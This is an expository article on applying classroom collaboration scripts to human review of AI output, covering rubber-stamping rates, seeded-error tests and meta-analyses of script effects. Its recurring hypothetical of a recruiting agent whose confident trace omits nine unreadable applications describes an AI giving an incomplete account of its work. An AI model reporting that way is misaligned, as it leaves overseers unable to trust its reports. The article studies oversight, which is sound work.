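# Collaboration scripts for human review of AI reasoning

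## What a collaboration script is, and why people approve AI work without checking it

A collaboration script is a set of instructions that specifies who does what, in which order and with which prompts, when people work together. Educational psychologists have spent two decades testing such scripts on students who learn in small groups with the help of computers, a field called computer-supported collaborative learning (CSCL). They wanted to know why groups left to themselves so often argue badly, and which instructions would make them argue better. Offices now have a similar problem. AI systems produce large volumes of reports, code and recommendations, and a person has to accept or reject each one, often accepting it without looking at how the system got there.

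A recruiter might ask an AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task on its own, to pick five candidates from eighty applications. Ten minutes later, the agent returns a shortlist, followed by three pages of clear, confident prose about which criteria it took from the job advert, how it weighed them, and why it ranked one candidate above another. At the bottom is an "approve" button. Nine of the eighty files were scans that the agent could not open, but the three pages don't mention them, so nothing on the screen looks wrong.

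The recruiter is a reviewer, or overseer, who must accept an AI system's output, reject it or send it back. The three pages are a reasoning trace, the written steps a model gives on the way to its answer. Rubber-stamping is pressing the button without checking whether that reasoning holds. Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong. The two often occur together, but a recruiter may rubber-stamp a shortlist that happens to be correct, which does no harm that day, or may read every line and still miss the nine scans.

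When users hand a task to an agent, they go from doing the work to checking it, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Review to Reuse*. They asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review completed runs that contained errors, and found that the reviews succeeded mainly when people compared several sources of evidence. For the recruiter, that would mean opening the folder of applications and counting them. A checkpoint that people merely click through gives "the appearance of oversight without its substance", according to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rejects the common response of reminding people to be careful, because it "treats attention as a personality trait", and adds that the supply of human judgment does not grow when agents produce more work.

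### How often people let AI output through

The most direct test comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and has an interest in the result. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval, so that figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with a seeded error, a known mistake placed among the outputs under review to test whether anyone catches it. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which the experimenters had replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

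Anthropic published these numbers when announcing that an automatic checker would take over the approvals, so it had an interest in a low score for humans. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The fall still looks like the result of habit. According to the same announcement, users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, which suggests that the habit depends more on the situation than on the person. However, a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does.

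Permission requests contain little reasoning, but Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested what people do with a full trace in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a moral scenario, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it and the model's verdict, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some traces had a planted contradiction, some had an invented detail (a "hallucination"), and some were missing a needed step (an "omission"). Participants flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the hallucinations, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the error-free traces, so some of the correct flags were probably luck.

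Such figures mix sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, with the criterion, which is how readily the reviewer rejects outputs in general. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but has no sensitivity.

In the experiment, trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and people who agreed more detected fewer errors. Confident wording lowered detection further but barely changed agreement or trust. Park and colleagues chose moral scenarios as a worst case because readers have no answer key, and people might detect more errors in arithmetic. But the recruiter's nine scans are an omission, and the recruiter isn't asked whether the reasoning contains an error.

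Everyday use looks healthier at first. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks of April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An AI classifier sorted each conversation by what the user mainly did with the output. "Direct use" meant taking it unchanged, "adapt" meant substantially reworking it for the user's own purposes, and "critique" meant criticising it and asking for specific changes. Direct use fell from 21% on trivial, private tasks to 13% on the highest-stakes ones. Adapting was the most common behaviour at every level, at 46%, 49%, 60% and 52% as the stakes rose. Critique peaked at 18%, on internal tasks of moderate importance, and rejection stayed between 1% and 2%.

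Shao and colleagues conclude that people mostly transform and question AI output instead of copying it. They are right that people do more than copy and paste, but adapting an answer is different from checking it. A recruiter who rewrites the shortlist in the house style has adapted the output, but the nine applicants are still missing. Critique, the category closest to review, never reaches a fifth of conversations. At the highest stakes, it can make up at most about 13%, given the shares of the other categories, while requests for explanation rise to 21%. The researchers warn that oversight may weaken where it matters most.

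Their data could err in either direction. Users may check or edit an answer after they leave the chat, which the data would miss. The sample also excludes Anthropic's agent products, where long traces and approval buttons are most common. Finally, the researchers tuned the classifier's instructions on only ten hand-labelled conversations per attribute, revising them until agreement with the human labels rose from 56% to 100%. Matching so few conversations is weak evidence that the classifier was accurate on the next quarter of a million.

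People seem to check AI work slightly less when it looks finished. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026), a study of 9,830 conversations from January 2026, found that when the model produced a document, an app or a piece of code, users gave more detailed directions but were less likely to question the reasoning (by 3.1 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or notice missing context (5.2). The differences are small and only correlations, and users who receive code may test it by running it instead.

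The share of people who rubber-stamp AI work depends heavily on what they are reviewing and on what they are asked to do on screen, so this evidence doesn't give a single rate. That dependence is why scripts are worth studying.

### Scripts in the head and scripts on the page

A collaboration script structures how a group works together by assigning roles, setting an order and supplying prompts. For example, a book group tired of one member talking while the others nod might adopt a script in which everyone brings a passage that bothered them. One member reads a passage aloud and says what it means, the person on the left must say what that reading misses, and only then may anyone else speak. Then the turn moves round the table. The script contains nothing about the book itself. EduTech Wiki's page *CSCL script* quotes the researchers Pierre Dillenbourg and Patrick Jermann, who describe a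 script as a contract covering such things as roles, turn-taking, work phases and the products due at the end.

The members of the group already had ideas about how a book evening goes, and those ideas led them to nod. *Toward a Script Theory of Guidance in Computer-Supported Collaborative Learning* (Fischer, Kollar and colleagues, 2013) starts from such ideas and sets out the script theory of guidance in seven principles. An internal script is what a person already knows and expects about how joint work should go. An external script comes from a source such as a teacher or an interface, and it guides people by changing which parts of their internal scripts they use.

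On this theory, people put an internal script together on the spot from smaller pieces, according to their goals and what the situation seems to invite. Fischer and colleagues give the example of an online forum where the reply button opens a two-line window with "clarification question" already in the subject line. Hardly anyone will write an elaborate counter-argument there. Similarly, a long text with an "approve" button under it presumably invites people who have clicked through many consent notices to approve it without checking.

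In the theory, a script has four kinds of pieces. Three are levels, from the whole activity down to the single step, and the fourth, the role, applies across all three. In the table, the argument example follows Fischer and colleagues, while the shortlist example extends the theory by analogy.

| Piece | What the person knows | In an argument between students | In the review of a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
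| Play | The whole activity, with its phases and roles | An argumentative dialogue | Checking a shortlist before it goes to the manager |
| Scene | One phase of the activity | Developing a counter-position to a claim | Looking for applicants the agent left out |
| Scriptlet | The steps within a phase | State a claim, then give evidence for it | Count the files, count the names in the trace, compare |
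| Role | Which activities belong to whom, across phases | Two people who advocate different positions | One person defends the list, another attacks it |

Fischer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Kollar, Fischer and Slotta of ninety secondary-school students, in which those with a more elaborate internal script for argument contributed more appropriate arguments to discussions. An external script can help a person use pieces of internal scripts that they already have but would not have put together unaided. It can also inhibit a habit, either by interrupting an automatic sequence or by requiring something incompatible with it.

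Inhibition is probably the more important of the two for AI review. Most recruiters know how to count files, but they don't do it because the shortlist already looks finished. Designers of AI interfaces use a device of this kind, called cognitive forcing. The interface makes people think before they can accept AI advice, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first.

How detailed a script's instructions should be depends on what the person can already do. According to the theory's seventh principle, a script teaches best when it addresses the highest level for which the person has already mastered the lower steps. For example, someone who can build an argument needs to be told "now argue against this", and a form with separate boxes for claim and evidence would get in the way. Over-scripting means prescribing so much that the script disrupts thinking or cooperation the person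 could have managed without it. Fading means removing parts of a script step by step as the person learns to do without them.

Researchers also classify external scripts by how fine-grained they are. A macro-script arranges phases and groups. For example, everyone might work alone first, then compare work in pairs, then discuss it as a class. A micro-script prompts individual contributions. In EduTech Wiki's example, student A makes an argument and student B receives a prompt to propose a counter-argument. The book group has a little of both, since the turn moves round the table and the person on the left has a set question to answer.

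That question matters because answering it requires a transactive contribution, one that criticises, refines or extends a partner's reasoning. The theory's fifth principle is that people learn knowledge better the more an activity requires them to apply it transactively. *Socio-Cognitive Scaffolding with Computer-Supported Collaboration Scripts* (Vogel, Wecker and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of script experiments, draws on a ranking by the psychologist Michelene Chi that puts transactive activity at the top. It is followed by constructive activity, such as summarising in one's own words, then active handling of the material, such as pointing at a line, and lastly passive reception. Scrolling through a reasoning trace is passive, and so for practical purposes is pressing "approve". An objection such as "Step four does not follow, because the advert lists that certificate as optional"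 is transactive.

The chat data offer weak evidence that this carries over. When a conversation with the AI ran into trouble and the user challenged the model's reasoning, Shao and colleagues found a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases, the highest share for any response they report. The evidence is weak because the same kind of classifier judged which outcomes were productive, and people who challenge a model may be the ones who already know the subject.

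The evidence for the theory is also weaker than its numbered principles suggest. Fischer and colleagues support it with earlier experiments, several of them their own. Most of these experiments originally had a different theoretical explanation, and Fischer and colleagues say that together they are not a definitive test. The case for using scripts depends less on the theory than on the average results, which Vogel and colleagues estimate as a small gain in subject knowledge and a large gain in collaboration skills.

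### From study groups to AI review

Vogel and colleagues summarise older research showing that learners without a script often do not explain, question or argue of their own accord. Small groups also tend to converge too early. *Collaboration scripts in computer-supported collaborative learning* (Jiao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a review of 53 studies, also reports unequal participation, free-riding and members who stay silent. Similar problems often appear when someone works with a chatbot, accepts its first plausible answer and leaves it to do nearly all the work.

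Unstructured work with an AI system may fail for the same reasons as unstructured group work, and if it does, the same remedies may help. Prieto, Asensio-Pérez and colleagues (2026) write in *Where's the Structure?* that, given what is known about human groups, "it stands to reason" that collaboration between people and AI will run into similar problems without a structure designed for it. They regard this assumption as increasingly confirmed, and cite studies of students who over-rely on generative AI or show what some researchers call "metacognitive laziness", which means putting less effort into planning and monitoring their own thinking.

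Those studies confirm that the failure happens, but they do not establish that it has the same cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. A student who free-rides can hide behind the others in the group. A reviewer usually works alone, with their own name on the approval, and may skip the check because the system has been right the last forty times. Skipping it saves effort and is reasonable until the system makes a mistake. A script that stops students from hiding in a group will not necessarily stop reviewers from relying on the system's record.

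Research on learning with AI hasn't settled the matter. Prieto and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2025 and analysed 62 empirical studies of people learning together with AI systems, nearly all of them in universities. In 24 studies, the researchers imposed no structure on the interaction. Of the other 38, 18 used a macro-structure and 25 a micro-structure, and some used both. In 52 studies, the AI served as an assistant to which students gave tasks or questions. Only 10 presented it as something like a teammate, and some of the studies where researchers called the AI a "teammate" or "co-designer" had given students an ordinary chatbot.

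By far the most common pattern was "AI creates, humans refine", which appeared in 46 studies. The student asks the AI to produce something, judges the result, and then requests changes or makes them. The recruiter is in almost the same position. The reverse pattern, in which the student creates something and the AI assesses it, appeared in 18 studies.

Only 13 of the 62 studies measured learning gains. Many more looked at the process or asked participants how they liked it. Prieto and colleagues also judged the studies too varied to pool, so their review does not estimate the average advantage of structured over unstructured work with AI. The review is a good overview of what researchers have tried, but it does little to settle whether scripts help people who work with an AI.

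### Where a reviewer differs from a student

Students use a script to learn, while reviewers use one to catch errors, so a script for reviewers can succeed without teaching them anything. Vogel and colleagues pooled results on subject knowledge and collaboration skills, not on the number of mistakes found. Recruiters could learn a lot about hiring from a script and still fail to catch the nine scans.

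The partner is also different. Members of a study group know roughly the same amount, and when they hesitate or lose track of the argument, they show each other where the weak spots are. An AI system's prose is just as fluent when it is wrong, and the experiment by Park and colleagues shows that a confident tone alone makes people detect fewer errors. The system may also draw on far more knowledge of the subject than the reviewer has. To make a transactive contribution, the reviewer must know enough to find the weak step, and a prompt to criticise cannot provide that knowledge.

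Some differences favour the reviewer. The trace stays on the screen, and the reviewer can criticise it without hurting anyone's feelings. A designer can also write half of the script straight into the software, and so has more control over the AI than a teacher has over a student. In 21 of the 38 structured studies that Prieto and colleagues found, part of the structure came from instructions to the language model.

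The most awkward difference may be volume. Students in script experiments hold a few discussions, each on material worth discussing. By Anthropic's account, a developer faces dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, most of them about safe commands. CSCL researchers usually hope that learners will absorb a script and stop needing it. But if reviewers miss errors because their attention fades over a session, and not because they never learned how to look, they may need the script most when a student would have outgrown it.

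## What scripting changes in argument and learning

Researchers know fairly well how scripts change the way students argue. They know less about what students learn from arguing that way, or whether it improves the students' work, which is what an employer of reviewers would care about. Two experiments with students in Munich show how much a script's effects on these outcomes can differ.

### Three boxes and a subject line

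In *Facilitating argumentative knowledge construction with computer-supported collaboration scripts*, Stegmann, Weinberger and Fischer (2007) divided 120 students of educational science into groups of three. Group members sat in different rooms and could talk only through a text-based discussion board. Each had read three pages on attribution theory, which explains people's motivation to learn by what they believe caused their successes and failures. For example, a pupil who blames his failure on a lack of talent, a cause within himself that won't change, has little reason to try again, whereas one who blames his own laziness has picked a cause he can change. The groups had 80 minutes to apply the theory to three cases. In one, a boy called Michael fails at mathematics and believes he has no talent for it, while his teacher thinks he is lazy.

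Some groups used a script for single arguments. The board showed them three boxes for a claim, its grounds and its qualifications, meaning the conditions that limit the claim. A student might claim that Michael's parents attribute his failure to talent, cite the father's words as grounds, and add that this holds only if the father is telling the truth. A button then copied the three parts into the message. Students could also skip the boxes and type directly into the message.

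Other groups had a script for argument sequences, which pre-filled the subject line of each message. The board labelled the first message of a thread "Argumentation", the reply to it "Counterargumentation" and the next reply "Integration", meaning a position that reconciles the two. After that, the labels alternated between counterargument and integration. Students could overwrite the labels.

Ten groups had the boxes, ten had the subject lines, ten had both and ten had neither. This 2×2 design let the researchers separate the effects of the two scripts and see whether the scripts interfered with each other.

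Trained coders split the discussion of one case into single statements and sorted them, for instance into claims with and without grounds. The students later took tests on their own. In two of them, they had to recall the parts of a good argument and of a good exchange, and compose examples about smoking. To test domain knowledge (knowledge of the subject itself), the researchers had the students analyse a new case and counted how many of the 32 points in an expert analysis they made. Because group members influence one another, the researchers analysed only one randomly chosen member per group, which left ten people per condition.

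| | No script | Boxes | Subject lines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claims, as a share of statements | 71% | 42% | 73% | 54% |
| Claims with grounds, as a share of statements | 11% | 35% | 15% | 29% |
| Test on single arguments (0 to 6 points) | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Test on argument sequences (0 to 6 points) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Gain in domain knowledge (percentage points) | 7.1 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 7.4 |

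Each script had a narrow effect. The boxes led students to give more grounds but did not improve the order of replies. The subject lines raised the share of messages with a counterargument from about 6% to about 18% but did not lead students to give more grounds. Neither script brought the discussions close to the ideal. Even with the boxes, about half of the statements were bare claims, and students rarely went on from a counterargument to an integration. They left about a quarter of the 655 prompts unanswered and used another 8% in ways the researchers had not intended.

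The large gains on the two argument tests call for some caution. The tests required students to give the same labels that the scripts had kept on the screen for 80 minutes, so those who had worked without a script were at a disadvantage. The coders could also see which script a group had used, because the prompts appeared in the text.

In the introduction to their meta-analysis, Vogel and colleagues write that students with a script outperformed the others on domain knowledge, but the original paper reports no statistically significant effect of either script. Students in all four conditions improved, from about 5% to about 15% of the expert's points. Students with only the subject lines gained twice as much as the control group, but those with both scripts gained no more than the control group. The meta-analysis's appendix lists three comparisons from this experiment, which all favour the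 scripts but have uncertainty intervals that include zero.

The experiment didn't show that scripts raise domain knowledge, but with ten people per condition, it couldn't rule out a useful gain either. Stegmann and colleagues call it inconclusive on this point. They suspect that the students spent their limited time on the form of their arguments, which left less for the theory.

### Working alone with a script

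A reviewer usually works alone, so the second experiment is closer to the recruiter's position. *Learning to argue online* (Weinberger, Stegmann and Fischer, 2010) used the same theory, three boxes and 80 minutes, but had some students work alone. Of the 72 participants, 54 worked in groups of three and 18 by themselves. Half the groups and half the individuals had the boxes. The researchers again analysed one member per group, which left 36 people, nine in each condition.

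They measured the work as well as the learning. They counted how often a student correctly connected a concept from the theory with a fact from the case of the boy who fails at mathematics, and how many different connections the student covered. The table rows show average counts and test scores per student.

| | Alone, no script | Alone, script | Group, no script | Group, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
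| Correct uses of the theory | 12.1 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Different aspects of the case covered | 8.3 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Claims with grounds or qualifications | 7.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 13.6 |
| Domain knowledge afterwards | 5.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Knowledge about argument afterwards | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Students who worked in groups with the script learned the most about both the theory and argument. Without a script, students in groups did no better than those working alone. The script therefore seems to have made group work useful, and its effect on domain knowledge did depend significantly on whether students worked together (p = 0.01).

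For people working alone, the same boxes seem to have done harm. Students with the script used the theory correctly twice and covered fewer than two aspects of the case, compared with twelve correct uses and eight aspects without it. Weinberger and colleagues attribute this to the extra work. Someone in a group can build a complete argument while the partners cover other parts of the case, but someone alone has to do both. The sizes of these differences are very uncertain because each condition had only nine people and individual results varied widely. The script's more harmful effect on people working alone was only just statistically significant.

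If the result carries over, a recruiter who has to enter a claim, grounds and qualifications for each of the agent's decisions might examine a few of them thoroughly and never count the files. But the students who worked alone had to build an analysis from nothing, whereas a reviewer starts from a finished one. The reviewer may be able to respond to a reasoning trace much as a group member responds to a partner, though neither experiment tested this.

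The script did not improve the groups' work on the case either. Members learned more with the script, but they made 7.0 correct uses of the theory, compared with 7.4 without it. Weinberger and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment in which prompts about the content of a case improved students' analyses but left them less able to apply the theory later. Prompts that gave students conflicting roles in the discussion helped them learn more but did not improve their analyses. Apparently, prompts can help students do a task well by sparing them some of the thinking.

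### The average over many experiments

Single experiments with nine or ten people per condition can easily mislead, so it is worth looking at the pooled results. To combine experiments that used different tests, researchers convert each result into an effect size, usually written *d* or *g*:

*d* = (average score with script − average score without script) ÷ standard deviation

In the second Munich experiment, the groups with a script scored 6.67 on domain knowledge and those without scored 3.56, a difference of 3.11 points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, was about 3.24. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a *d* of 0.96. A correction for small samples lowers it to 0.91, the value Vogel and colleagues enter in their meta-analysis.

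Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect is easier to picture as the percentage of students using a script who score above the average of those without one. If the script had no effect, this would be about 50%. An effect of 0.39 raises it to 65%, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students’ argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* (2023), a research summary written for teachers. The last column below converts effects in the same way, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

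| Meta-analysis and outcome | Comparisons | Effect size | Script users above the average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel and colleagues, domain knowledge | 33 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Vogel and colleagues, collaboration skills | 12 | 0.95 | 83% |
| The same without two outliers | 10 | 0.65 | 74% |
| Radkowitsch and colleagues, domain knowledge | 54 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Radkowitsch and colleagues, collaboration skills | 23 | 0.72 | 76% |
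| The same without two outliers | 21 | 0.59 | 72% |

Vogel and colleagues pooled 24 studies with 2,825 participants, whose average age was about 20. Participants worked with a script for four hours on average, but for only twelve minutes in one study. *Good for learning, bad for motivation?* (Radkowitsch, Vogel and Fischer, 2020) pooled 53 studies with 5,616 learners. Both meta-analyses compare scripted groups with groups that worked together without a script. "Collaboration skills" includes knowing how to build an argument or organise joint work.

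The later meta-analysis, by Radkowitsch and colleagues, gives stronger evidence for the small gain in domain knowledge. Vogel and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect benefit but not harm, and reported 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. Their interval for domain knowledge runs from 0.04 to 0.36. At 95%, it would run from about 0.01 to 0.39, which barely excludes zero. Radkowitsch and colleagues report a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.33, and their corrections for unpublished studies lower the average only slightly, to 0.21 or 0.22.

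True effects vary from study to study around the average of 0.24. The variance that Radkowitsch and colleagues estimate implies that a new script could have an effect anywhere between roughly −0.2 and 0.65, so a designer who writes their own script could do some harm, even if scripts help on average.

The gains in collaboration skills are larger but less uniform. The second Munich experiment is one of the two outliers in the later meta-analysis, with an effect of more than three standard deviations on knowledge about argument. The students with the script scored only about two points higher, but the effect size is large because this difference is divided by the standard deviation, and scores within each condition hardly varied. As in the first experiment, the test covered the components that the script had displayed.

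The two meta-analyses are not independent. The second uses the first's search terms and selection criteria and shares many of its studies, and Frank Fischer co-wrote both, as well as both Munich experiments. Of the 33 comparisons on domain knowledge in the first, 20 came from Germany. Their average effect size was only 0.11, so the German studies, at least, did not inflate the overall result.

### Which scripts teach more

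Results vary widely, and differences in script features may explain some of the variation. The script theory of guidance predicts that students learn more when a script makes them respond to a partner's reasoning. Consistent with this, Vogel and colleagues report an average effect on domain knowledge of 0.22 for scripts that prompt such responses (transactive prompts) and 0.05 for scripts that don't.

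Only the average for transactive prompts differs significantly from zero, but this is not enough to conclude that transactive prompts work and others don't. That average is based on 27 comparisons, while the average for other prompts is based on only six and has an interval from −0.46 to 0.56. The difference between the two averages is not significant (p = 0.60). The researchers put the statistical power of this test at 8%, which means it would miss a real difference of the size they observed about eleven times out of twelve.

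For collaboration skills, the scripts without transactive prompts did better on average than those with them (2.15 against 0.62). Vogel and colleagues suggest that these skills may depend more on repeated practice than on responding to a partner. However, the higher average comes from three comparisons, two of which are the outliers, so it is probably best to ignore it.

Radkowitsch and colleagues instead sorted scripts by the type of activity they prompted. The type closest to transactive work is negotiation, in which learners criticise, question and elaborate on each other's contributions. Scripts that prompted only negotiation had an average effect on domain knowledge of 0.22, with an interval that just includes zero. Scripts that also had learners share information averaged 0.43, but in only four comparisons, and the differences between the types were again not significant. The researchers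 noticed that some of the negotiation scripts told students to discuss without first having them exchange what they knew. It seems plausible that people criticise better when they know what information the other person has.

That would matter for review, where the reviewer often has less subject knowledge than the AI system. A designer might respond by adding help with the content, such as a worked example of a good shortlist. Vogel and colleagues distinguish three levels of such help. Scripts with guidance on how to use the material, such as worked examples, had an average effect of 0.30 on domain knowledge. The average was 0.14 for scripts with background information alone and 0.18 for scripts with no help on content. Here too, the differences were not significant (p = 0.68), and the power was 11%.

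These results don't refute either idea, and both are easy enough to try. They are still theories about what should work, though the averages lean in their favor.

### Better learners or better work

In the meta-analysis, the average effect of scripts on domain knowledge was 0.31 in studies where researchers tested students individually afterwards and −0.02 in studies where they scored the group as a whole. This is the comparison closest to oversight, but it gets little attention in the meta-analysis, which lists it among the "further moderators".

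An approved shortlist is also a joint product of the recruiter and the agent. If scripts teach individuals without improving the joint product, they are good for training but poor for quality control.

The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and Vogel and colleagues had no theory that predicted it. Studies that score groups may also differ from the others in their subjects, tasks and scripts. But the second Munich experiment found the same pattern within a single study, where groups learned more with the script but did no better on the case.

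One of the pooled studies comes closer to professional work. Rummel, Spada and Hauser (2009) wrote a script for physicians and psychotherapists who had to agree on a diagnosis and a therapy plan. Teams with the script scored lower on domain knowledge than teams without one (−0.48), and teams whose script added prompts for reflection also scored slightly lower than those without one (−0.16). Each condition had only eight teams and both intervals include zero, so the scripts may have made no difference, but there is no sign that they produced better plans.

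### Does better argument bring knowledge?

Many scripts for argument assume that people who argue better will also understand the subject better. Wecker and Fischer (2014), in *Where is the evidence?*, tested this assumption with a meta-regression of 17 comparisons from 12 studies. They asked whether the programmes that improved argument the most also raised knowledge the most. They compared programmes because few studies report the correlation between argument and learning among their own students.

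Across 1,235 learners, the programmes improved argument by 0.39 on average and knowledge by 0.00. Comparisons with larger gains in argument tended to show larger gains in knowledge, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance, according to Clearing House Unterricht's summary of the work.

With 17 data points, only a strong relation would have been clear. Even a clear relation would have been weak evidence, because programmes that improve argument a lot may also be better made in other ways. The average of zero is harder to dismiss. It is lower than the 0.20 and 0.24 found in the other two meta-analyses, probably because Wecker and Fischer looked only at programmes for argument and included diagrams as well as scripts.

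The average effect also depended on how researchers measured argument. It was 0.79 on tests of what students knew about good arguments, 0.72 when coders looked for elements such as claims and justifications in the discussion, and 0.40 when researchers judged whether what students said was plausible and correct. Only two studies used that last measure. Correctness is the measure that matters for someone reviewing AI output, because a well-formed objection to the wrong step does not help the recruiter.

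### When students let the AI do the reasoning

None of these experiments involved an AI partner, but a recent study found a similar gap between good results and active engagement. In *Unpacking Interaction Profiles and Strategies in Human-AI Collaborative Problem Solving* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), students at universities in Beijing worked on an open-ended problem with four AI agents that played fellow students. Half the students discussed how artificial general intelligence might help small academic disciplines, and the other half discussed its safety risks. They had 45 minutes to talk to the agents and hand in a written answer, which experts rated. The researchers didn't tell the students how to work with the agents.

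They coded everything the students said and let a clustering algorithm sort the 173 students with complete records by what they mostly did.

- **Delegated reasoning** (78 students): they mainly asked the agents for reasons and explanations, in 40% of their coded moves.
- **Concerted interpretation** (55 students): they mainly reasoned and developed ideas themselves, on the basis of what the agents had said.
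- **Delegated elaboration** (40 students): they mainly asked the agents to expand on ideas, and did more than the others to steer the discussion.

The students who delegated the reasoning got the highest ratings, about half a standard deviation above those who reasoned for themselves. This was the only significant difference in performance between the groups. The students who reasoned for themselves reported more self-regulation (planning and monitoring their own work), scoring 4.12 against 3.84 on the questionnaire.

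Hao and colleagues go too far in attributing these differences mainly to how the students worked with the AI. Their reason is that the three clusters of students had similar knowledge test scores and attitudes to AI beforehand. But the students chose their own way of working, and those who delegated may have been better at writing prompts or more interested in a high mark. The clusters also overlap considerably on the researchers' own measure of separation, and students reported their own self-regulation. There was no knowledge test at the end, so the study can't show whether anyone learned more.

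Even so, the result is plausible. If the AI reasons well about a topic, a student who leaves the reasoning to it will hand in a good answer. However, the task contained no planted errors, and a reviewer is useful mainly when the AI is wrong. A way of working that usually gives the best results could give the worst in those cases.

The coding is more worrying for oversight than the ratings, because students in all three groups almost never doubted or challenged what the agents said. Such moves made up only 1% to 3% of the total. Getting people to think for themselves may not be enough to make them object, since the students who did their own reasoning challenged the agents no more than the others did and expressed agreement far more often, in 16% of their moves compared with 3% or 4%.

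### What a designer can carry over

The most dependable finding for a designer is that people's writing follows the form on the screen. A pre-filled subject line takes almost no effort to add, and it tripled the counterarguments in Munich. But the effects were narrow, and a script for grounds did not produce counterarguments. A designer who wants the recruiter to look for missing applicants should therefore ask about them specifically, and not rely on a general box for objections. The designer should also expect people to skip prompts. The students in Munich left a quarter of theirs unanswered in a supervised session, and a busy recruiter will probably skip more.

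The evidence does not show that a script will help reviewers catch more errors. The coders in Munich gave credit for claims supported by grounds, whether or not the claims were right. A company that counts its reviewers' objections would see the number rise after introducing a script, and could easily mistake that for better oversight.

Time is another reason for caution. In both Munich experiments, everyone had the same 80 minutes, so filling in boxes left less time for the case. Reviewers with a fixed time per item face the same trade-off, and they work alone. This is a reason to keep the script short and begin with whatever the reviewer must not miss. The recruiter, for example, would compare the number of files with the number of names before writing anything about the agent's reasoning.

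The gains in collaboration skills are the largest in this literature, so a company could reasonably hope that its reviewers will learn to look for counterarguments and keep doing it without prompts. But the Munich researchers tested their students minutes after the discussion ended, when the labels were still fresh in their minds. Neither of these two experiments tested whether a recruiter would still look for counterarguments a month after the prompts were removed.

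## Measure how closely reviewers check

A company that introduces a review script will want to know whether its reviewers now check more closely. It can't tell from the approval rates, review times and comments it probably already records, because each can change for reasons unrelated to checking.

### What the usual records miss

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses all three kinds of record for 400 people who regularly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median delay between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

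Yu and colleagues believe that the reviewers had slipped into approving by habit. They reason that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before, whereas the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But comments mostly record faults, so if the agents' code improved, someone who read every line would also approve more and comment less. All four main agents received updates that year, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. The delay doesn't show how closely reviewers checked either, because it includes the hours before anyone opened the code.

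A company learns even less by checking only that a review took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI projects on GitHub. Among code changes that showed no sign of AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. Yet by June 2026, reviewers wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines on those changes as in early 2024. For changes made with AI, the figure was 36% of the earlier level. Reviewers may well have paid less attention, but these numbers don't measure how many errors they missed.

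### A test with known answers

A company can tell a justified approval from a careless one only if it knows which outputs were wrong, which it can arrange with a seeded-error test. The company mixes outputs that contain a known error with outputs that someone has independently confirmed as correct, and reviewers accept or reject them as usual. Reviewers know that their work sometimes includes test errors, but not which outputs contain them. The company then counts the rejections in each group, and its software holds back any output with a planted error that a reviewer approves.

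Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors where natural ones are too rare to test people on. They also insist on counting false alarms, meaning rejections of correct work. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a test of peer review in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of only 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine. Without a count of false alarms, that average doesn't show whether the reviewers who found more errors were better judges or simply complained about more things.

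The correct outputs need to be prepared as carefully as the wrong ones. If a supposedly correct shortlist contains a real mistake, a recruiter who spots it is recorded as having raised a false alarm.

The company's test should count reviewers' final decisions, because reviewers may notice an error without changing what they record. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own rating in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases without one.

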